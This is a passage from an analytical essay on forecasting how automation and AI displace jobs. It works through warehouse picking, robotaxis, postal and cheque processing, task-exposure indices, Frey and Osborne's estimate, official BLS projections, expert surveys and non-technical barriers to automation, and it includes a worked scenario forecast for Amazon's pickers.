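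Another error is to count only one residual task when there are several. The first three tasks in O\*NET's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* are checking the load's documents, making sure the cargo is secure and checking the vehicle. These tasks add to the hours of work that remain, even if firms give them to other people.

A test can also be easier than the job. The laboratory robot that exceeded one estimate of human picking speed in 2019 could take any item in the bin, but a warehouse robot has to pick the one the customer ordered. Even when a test is realistic, a good average can obscure rare failures that are too serious to accept. In 2022, Cruise ranked best in California for how rarely a human had to take over from the software, but it lost its permit the next year after a single crash and the way the company handled it.

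Growing output can hide a saving in labour. The deposit department at Cabot Bank cut its staff per million cheques by a fifth, but its total staff more than doubled because the bank was handling far more cheques.

A forecast can also predict job losses too late if it overlooks two other possibilities. Firms may redesign the workflow to avoid the difficult task, as American health insurers did by receiving claims as data, so that they didn't need software that could read forms. Or the whole workflow may disappear, as much of cheque processing did when people began paying in other ways.

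Errors in a forecast can cancel out. Someone who predicted in 1995 that software would eliminate most cheque-processing jobs by 2020 might have got the number about right for the wrong reason. To judge the method, we have to check the steps of the forecast as well as the result.

### Three dates that forecasts often merge

"When robots can pick as well as people" could mean the year they match people in a test, the year they become cheaper than people in daily use, or the year employment visibly falls. Brooks similarly distinguishes the speed of research from the speeds of large-scale deployment and economic change. He thinks many people wrongly expect all three to move at the same pace.

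| Work | Matched people in a test | Cost less than people in use | Visible fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | 2019, if the robot may take any item | Not known for mixed goods | None by October 2026 |
| Robotaxis | By about 2024, on crash rates | Not known | Perhaps 2026, in Los Angeles |
| Long-haul trucks | Not yet shown | Not yet shown | None from automation |
| Postal addresses | Never fully | By 1999, for addresses software could read | From 1999 |
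| Cheques | Not by 1999 | From 1994, for clear amounts | After 2000, as people wrote fewer cheques |
| Business documents | 2024, for questions about a page | Varies between firms | Before 2020, mostly for other reasons |

The dates can come in a different order. Postal jobs began to disappear when software could read only about half of handwritten addresses, because it only had to be cheaper than people on the addresses it could read. A robotaxi company, however, can't remove the driver for only the easy half of a trip.

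At least seven years have passed since the 2019 picking test without a visible fall in employment. The Los Angeles figures for robotaxis come about six years after Waymo's first public driverless service. These gaps are only loosely comparable, because the 2019 robot had an easier task than a warehouse picker, while Waymo's service was already doing real work. The table also gives no firm date for when either kind of machine became cheaper than people, which would matter most to a buyer.

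Software probably spreads faster than hardware once it works. The Postal Service could upgrade computers it had already installed, while Waymo has to acquire and equip every car. But hardware can also spread quickly. According to Huxiu, Amazon put its Hercules shelf-carrying robot into six European warehouses within three months in 2017. Installation alone is therefore unlikely to explain Amazon's slow expansion of its picking arms. The arms are probably still not good enough, or not cheap enough, to justify a faster rollout.

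### When the method works

The method worked best for postal addresses between 1999 and 2003. Typing addresses was almost all of a keyer's job, and the Postal Service measured the software on real mail. Every extra address the software read left one fewer to type, and the rest took about as long to type as before. Mail volume also changed much more slowly than the read rate.

We can't tell from one success which of these conditions were necessary, but we can compare it with the other cases. Cabot Bank also had a read rate from live work, and its cheques were separate cases too, but the software saved much less labour than we would expect from the read rate because typing amounts was only one part of the work. This suggests that the residual task making up most of the job is an important condition.

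Amazon's stowing robot shows why errors have to be quick to fix. Hudson and colleagues found it nearly as fast as people, but it would have saved no labour if each defect had taken a person just under three minutes to fix. A forecaster who checked everything except how long errors took to fix would have expected job losses too soon.

It also matters whether one failure spoils other work. In *The Last Human Gate*, the best AI model passed 95 per cent of individual project reviews but got every review right for only 77 per cent of projects. The weakest model's figures were 74 and 25 per cent. If a company needs every review in a project to be right, the score for single reviews overstates the weakest model's usefulness about threefold.

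Data-entry keyers are a more awkward counterexample. Their job consists mostly of reading and typing, each case can be handled separately, and errors are often easy to fix. Yet much of the decline in their jobs probably came from online forms, an effect that reading tests don't measure. Better software is more likely to remove jobs when these conditions hold, but something else may remove them first.

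The postal case shows a limit of the method. Most of the conditions already held in 1995, but as late as 1997 the software could read so little handwriting that there was no trend to extend. Forecasters probably can't use the method until machines handle a substantial share of real cases.

The forecasts are also unreliable for the last few jobs. The television station WRAL reported officials as saying that machines could read virtually all addresses and that all 55 centres were closing, but one was still open in 2024. On this evidence, the method is most useful in the middle of a decline. This is less impressive than predicting the start, but it could still give workers and employers several years to prepare.

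### Better measures than a benchmark score

A forecaster with access to a company's records should follow these five measures:

- The share of all cases the machine attempts. A robot that receives only easy items can succeed nearly every time and still leave people most of the work.
- The exception rate, as a share of all cases. Companies may keep it secret, as did all seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned.
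- The cost of errors, in repair time and damaged goods.
- Human minutes per unit, including supervision and support. Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, but that ratio leaves out everyone who cleans, charges and repairs them.
- The number of machines in use, and how much work each one does.

Improving one of these measures can do very little for another. Hudson and colleagues aim to cut their robot's harmless failures, in which it keeps hold of the item, from 9 per cent of attempts to about 3 per cent. That would make the robot faster but save hardly any repair work, because only defects need a person to fix them.

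The number of machines can matter more than how good each one is. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. If 3,000 cars do the work of 5,000 full-time drivers, as estimated earlier, the planned 20,000 would do the work of about 33,000. Getting those cars onto the road would affect the labour saving much more than slightly better driving would. The cars are only planned, though, and mileage is a poor measure of output because, according to Hubbard, nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger.

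### A forecast for Amazon's pickers

Amazon's fabric-pod warehouses have the best published data, so they are a good place to try these measures by forecasting how many hours people will spend picking there in 2030, compared with 2026.

People put items into the pods more than 14 billion times a year, and somebody has to pick nearly all of them out again. If a picker handles 300 items an hour, 14 billion picks take about 47 million hours, or 26,000 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year. That rate is between the 243 an hour at which Amazon's workers stow and the 400 that the picking contest's organisers estimated. Amazon must employ more pickers than this, since people wait, train and work part-time, and it has other kinds of warehouse. Even twice that number would be only about 3 per cent of its workforce.

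The starting values come from Amazon's trial in early 2025. As calculated earlier, a robot that performed as it did in the trial would leave 428 of every 1,000 items for people to handle. People would also have to fix a problem after about a third of its 57 failed attempts, or 19.

The slow case below assumes the robot keeps performing as it did in the trial, while the other cases assume it improves. Picking 1,000 items entirely by hand takes 200 minutes.

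| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items left to people, per 1,000 | 428 | 330 | 240 |
| Minutes for each of those items | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Errors to repair, per 1,000 | 19 | 15 | 10 |
| Minutes per repair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes of supervision, per 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total human minutes, per 1,000 | 155 | 108 | 68 |
| Share of picking in areas with robots, 2030 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
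| Robot arms needed | 1,300 | 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Full-time jobs saved, compared with no robots | 400 | 3,400 | 12,100 |
| Change in picking hours, 2026 to 2030 | +40% | +28% | −5% |

All three cases assume that Amazon picks 41 per cent more items in 2030 than in 2026. It would need that much growth over four years if sales doubled in eight, which is roughly what its internal plan for 2033 implies. The number of arms is based on the assumption that a five-arm station picks 300 items an hour for 20 hours a day.

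The middle case seems the most likely. In October 2026, Amazon had only thousands of robot arms in total, including those that move packages, and it doesn't expect to expand its use of Vulcan until 2027. Reaching 6,000 arms that pick products by 2030 would be a rapid expansion, and reaching 17,000 would require Amazon to start ordering them in large numbers soon. In the middle case, people spend more hours picking in 2030 than in 2026, even though the robots do work that would otherwise need 3,400 more full-time pickers.

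The biggest uncertainty is how many robots Amazon installs. The share of picking in areas with robots varies tenfold between the slow and fast cases, while the labour saved per item in those areas varies only threefold. The two aren't independent, since Amazon will buy more robots if they work well.

Sales growth matters almost as much. If Amazon picked no more items in 2030 than in 2026, picking hours would fall by 9 per cent in the middle case instead of rising by 28. The repair times are guesses, and in the slow case the robots would save no labour if each repair took a little over four minutes. Amazon could also switch from fabric pods to open totes, which are easier for robots, or drop Vulcan as it dropped Blue Jay.

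Even the fast case would be hard for outsiders to detect, because its 12,100 jobs are spread over four years and several countries, while US warehouses alone employ about 458,000 stock clerks and order fillers. Amazon could make the forecast much easier to check by publishing how many of its robot arms pick products and how many items people pick instead.

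## Other ways of forecasting displacement and how they have done

The forecast for Amazon's pickers relied on detailed records from one company, and few occupations have similar records. Other methods use less detail but cover hundreds of occupations at once. Some forecasters score jobs by how much of the work AI could do, while others extend past employment trends or ask people who follow the technology.

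### How an exposure index is calculated

Most exposure indices start with a list of an occupation's tasks, usually from O\*NET. Researchers rate each task from 0 to 1 for how well AI could do it or speed it up, then take a weighted average:

$$E = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the rating of task $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and usually reflect how important each task is to the job. Here is an invented example for a hotel's night receptionist:

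| Task | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking bookings and payments | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Answering routine questions | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Writing the nightly report | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Being on site for emergencies | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.9 |

The job is 90 per cent exposed, but the hotel can't cut it because someone has to be there all night in case of an emergency. An office with ten clerks could have the same average exposure but need nine fewer people, if one clerk could do the remaining tenth of everyone's work. Gans therefore wants forecasters to ask which tasks are exposed and how the rest fit together.

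A high rating also doesn't mean that AI can do a task alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes a widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. If tasks are weighted by working hours, a job that scores 0.9 might lose only 45 per cent of its hours.

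In August 2026 the Bureau combined five measures into one classification. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked occupations on each measure, took the median rank for each type of measure, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories. The highest category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed.

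The categories compare occupations only with each other, so some would rank near the top even if AI could do very little. The three estimates of what AI could do assume technology no newer than mid-2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that none of the five measures accounts for bottlenecks, and that a category is not a forecast of job losses. An index can help a forecaster choose which occupations to study, but she still has to find out what work would be left for people.

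### Scoring a task by its weakest step

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) tried to build bottlenecks into the score. They divided work into 2,087 activities and had four language models rate each one for how well AI could do it and how much harm a failure could cause. An activity scores 1 if AI can do it fully and a failure would cause little harm. It scores at most 0.3 if a failure could lead to a serious lawsuit, and 0 if a failure could injure or kill someone.

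Gao and Huang then give each task the score of its lowest-scoring activity, an idea they took from the O-ring model. A task with four activities that score 1 and one that scores 0 gets a 0, rather than the average of 0.8, because a person still has to be involved.

For whole occupations, however, they go back to a weighted average of the task scores. If each of the night receptionist's tasks were a single activity, her job would still score 0.9. Taking the lowest score here too would fix this, but it would probably put most occupations at or near zero, since few jobs consist entirely of tasks AI can do.

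Only 41 of the 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more. Data scientists scored highest, at 0.71, and dishwashers scored 0. The ranking hardly changed when Gao and Huang made the rules about risk stricter or looser, but they didn't test the ranking against employment. The rule about injuries is too strict. Under that rule, driving a taxi should score 0 because it can kill people, yet Waymo's cars give hundreds of thousands of rides a week without a driver.

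The scores for individual activities are more useful than the occupational ranking for someone following a bottleneck capability. An activity is a good candidate for the bottleneck if it lowers the score of an otherwise automatable task to 0. The risk rating gives a first indication of whether better technology alone would remove the bottleneck.

### Linking AI tests to jobs

Felten, Raj and Seamans started from AI's progress instead of rating tasks directly. They took ten uses of AI, such as recognising images and translating languages, and asked people in an online survey how closely each was related to the abilities that O\*NET lists, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. They then scored each occupation by how much it depends on the abilities most related to AI. Well-educated office workers such as lawyers and management analysts came out as the most exposed, the reverse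 of what people would have expected from earlier waves of automation.

Tolan, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, linked 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 59 kinds of work task. Using abilities as the link let them score tasks for which nobody had yet built an AI system. They also found that AI might affect some jobs that earlier automation had not affected. But they judged progress by how much research each benchmark attracted, and researchers can publish a lot about a problem without getting much closer to solving it.

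Gupta and Kumar use a similar method, and some of their ability scores show how much judgement it involves:

| Ability | AI score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.95 | About 87 per cent on a test of general knowledge |
| Near vision | 0.30 | Vision models |
| Manual dexterity | 0.10 | "No physical capability" |
| Static strength | 0.00 | "No physical capability" |

A picker whose job depended equally on near vision and manual dexterity would score 0.2. That score may be fair for a language model, but not for Amazon's stowing robot, which was already nearly as fast as people. These abilities are also too broad to be much use for assessing picking, since a robot that can lift a box may be unable to lift a pair of scissors.

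Gupta and Kumar then adjust the scores for how easily an AI agent could handle the whole workflow and how fast firms in each region will adopt AI. They predict that by 2030, 93 per cent of the 236 occupations they studied will be at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco area. By my reading of their formula, their assumptions about adoption give a factor for 2030 of 0.91 in San Francisco and 0.69 in New York, which alone makes the same job score about a quarter lower in New York. Judges are among the highest-scoring occupations, although the law would have to change before AI could replace them.

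In 23 countries between 2012 and 2019, before current AI, a version of the Felten measure had no clear relationship with employment growth. Among occupations that used computers heavily, the more exposed ones grew faster. This kind of mapping can still alert a forecaster to an advance that affects several jobs at once. Better machine vision, for example, could help a robot find a book in a bin and a car spot a cyclist. But to predict when picking or driving jobs will disappear, a forecaster needs results from robots and cars doing the actual work.

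### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

The best-known estimate of jobs at risk came from Frey and Osborne's 2013 study. Machine-learning experts judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and an algorithm learned which job features went with their answers. It then scored 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of the American workforce. The occupations it rated as high risk accounted for 47 per cent of the jobs.

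Researchers at the University of Mannheim later put the figure at 9 per cent, and the OECD put it at 14 per cent. Both used surveys of individual workers, because people with the same job title may do different work. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that the Mannheim model also used workers' sex, education and income. In that model, a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from automation than a man who had driven a taxi for decades.

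They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain the gap. This is a weak argument, because a long-haul driver's work differs greatly from that of someone delivering machinery. But the gap with the OECD is smaller than it looks. The OECD's 14 per cent covers only jobs with more than a 70 per cent chance of being automatable. Another 32 per cent of jobs have a chance of between 50 and 70 per cent, so a 50 per cent cut-off would raise the OECD's figure to 46 per cent.

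The algorithm also sometimes disagreed with the experts who trained it. They had labelled waiters as safe, but it gave the occupation a 94 per cent chance of automation, as the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out. Osborne and Frey said the algorithm had been "proven right" by Eatsa, a restaurant chain that opened without waiters. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, when the United States still had 2.6 million waiters.

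Osborne and Frey say that the 47 per cent was never a prediction, because they gave no date and were estimating only what technology could do. It therefore can't be scored as a jobs forecast. But *The Future of Employment* did give a rough period for the jobs it classed as safe, saying that occupations needing a lot of creativity, such as fashion designer, were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades". It rated dishwashers as much more at risk. Gao and Huang's index reverses this order, with fashion designers among the 15 most exposed occupations and dishwashers at zero. Neither ranking shows what will happen to employment, but the reversal shows how quickly a list of bottlenecks can go out of date.

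### Whether jobs said to be at risk have declined

Michael Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, looked at 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly faster than employment overall. Employment in the ten that earlier computers had hardly affected, such as truck drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers, grew by 13.9 per cent.

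Handel also calculated that an occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter each decade to lose 47 per cent of its jobs in 20 years. Only about 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they held 9 per cent of jobs in 1999. Osborne and Frey would object that they never predicted such a fall. Handel's data also end before current AI models, so his results are a good test of the forecasts made around 2015 but a poor guide to the next decade.

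The ranking of occupations by risk proved more accurate than the warnings of mass job losses. The OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, by Georgieff and Milanez, found that, across 21 countries, employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. It also found that countries facing more risk in 2012 later had faster employment growth overall.

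More recent tests have found stronger signs of an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP and reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. It also reported that older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. If AI is the cause, firms seem to be reducing junior hiring first, which is easy to miss in figures for an occupation's total employment.

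The 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI shrank only slightly overall, but the 17 other than medical secretaries shrank by 1.6 per cent in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. Both results could partly reflect other changes, such as firms correcting for too much hiring during the pandemic. But a forecaster who relied on the studies from before 2020 would probably now be too confident that exposure doesn't matter.

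### How official projections include AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in about 800 occupations ten years ahead, mainly by extending past trends. It changes a projection to account for a new technology only if the evidence is convincing. It used the Felten scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations to research for the effects of AI.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two earlier examples. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were already replacing film, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of people who process photographs would fall by 24 per cent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by 67 per cent, nearly three times as much. In the 2010s, the Bureau made no adjustment for driverless trucks because regulation and safety concerns made their effect too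 uncertain, and it was right about truck drivers.

Handel's data allow a wider check. These are some of the projections for 2008 to 2018:

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
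| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| All the occupations Handel studied | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exact, but only because large errors cancelled out. Across the 26 occupations with comparable figures, the average error was about 15 percentage points. Some of the biggest errors had little to do with automation. The Bureau attributes most of the fall in telemarketing jobs to caller ID and do-not-call lists, and the fall in programming jobs to offshoring.

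The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative jobs will fall by 4 per cent, or 752,100, partly because of AI. It forecasts that the number of data scientists, the most exposed occupation in Gao and Huang's index, will grow by 34.6 per cent because firms will need them to develop and use AI.

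These projections can't show mass unemployment, because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs wouldn't change. The Bureau also says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past.

Even so, official projections estimate how demand for the work will change, which bottleneck forecasts usually don't. A forecaster could start with the projected growth in an industry's output and apply her own estimate of human minutes per unit. If she just subtracted her job losses from the Bureau's projection, she might count some of them twice, because the projection may already include some effect of the same technology.

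### Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, do a shop assistant's job by 2031 and work as a surgeon by 2053. The essay forecast was too late, since chatbots could write passable essays by the end of 2022. The truck forecast looks reasonable, since Aurora's trucks now carry freight without a driver on some routes. However, the researchers were predicting what machines could do, not how many drivers would lose their jobs.

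The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers' median estimate was 45 years until machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, but about 120 years until machines would be able to do every occupation, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. The estimates also change quickly. The median date for automating every occupation was 2164 in a similar survey in 2022 and 2116 a year later.

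The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, a narrower question: when will AI outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single one that AI is slow to master could put the date decades after AI had mastered most of the others.

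These dates may also be too late. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst and AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

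In Todd's results, forecasters underestimated AI progress and revenue over a short period, whereas most forecasts about pickers and drivers expected job losses too soon. Forecasters can make both errors at once. Someone following a bottleneck capability could check her date for it against a panel's forecast, and perhaps move the panel's date earlier, but she would need other evidence for how long firms will take to act on it.

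### Barriers that better technology does not remove

In April 2026 SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 14,245 workers about automation in their jobs. It also asked about non-technical barriers, meaning anything that would plausibly stop automation from fully replacing a person even if the technology existed. SHRM lists four main kinds:

- The law requires a person.
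- Customers prefer a person.
- A person is cheaper.
- The employer's own policies or practices prevent it.

SHRM classes a job as having a high risk of displacement if at least half of its tasks are already automated and it has no such barrier. It estimates that 20 per cent of American jobs meet the first condition, but only 5.1 per cent, or about 7.9 million, meet both. The share meeting both would be about 8 per cent if barriers were equally common in all jobs, but it is lower because workers in highly automated jobs report more barriers. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, 51 per cent of jobs are at least half automated and 78 per cent have a barrier.

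The definition is only a rough guide to which jobs will be lost. The night receptionist would count as high risk if her hotel automated her other tasks and she reported no barrier, although the hotel would still need someone there for emergencies. The survey also depends on workers' judgement, and people may overestimate how much customers want to deal with them. Among jobs with a barrier, the share in which workers named customer preference fell from 74 per cent in 2025 to 63 per cent in 2026. SHRM suggests that customers may be getting used to AI, or that workers may be less sure that customer preference will protect them.

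SHRM also compared its risk estimates with job advertisements. Between November 2022 and April 2026, advertisements fell by about 25 per cent in the lower-risk half of occupations and by around 40 per cent in the rest. Hiring was unusually strong in 2022, and the high-risk occupations are concentrated in a few industries, so automation may not be the cause.

The list of barriers is probably more useful to a forecaster than the estimate of 7.9 million jobs, because the evidence she needs depends on the kind of barrier. If human labor is cheaper than the machine, she should follow wages and the machine's price. If the law is the obstacle, as with the rule that truck drivers must put out warning triangles, she should follow waiver applications and rule changes. She could not tell from a grasping score or a read rate when either barrier was about to fall.
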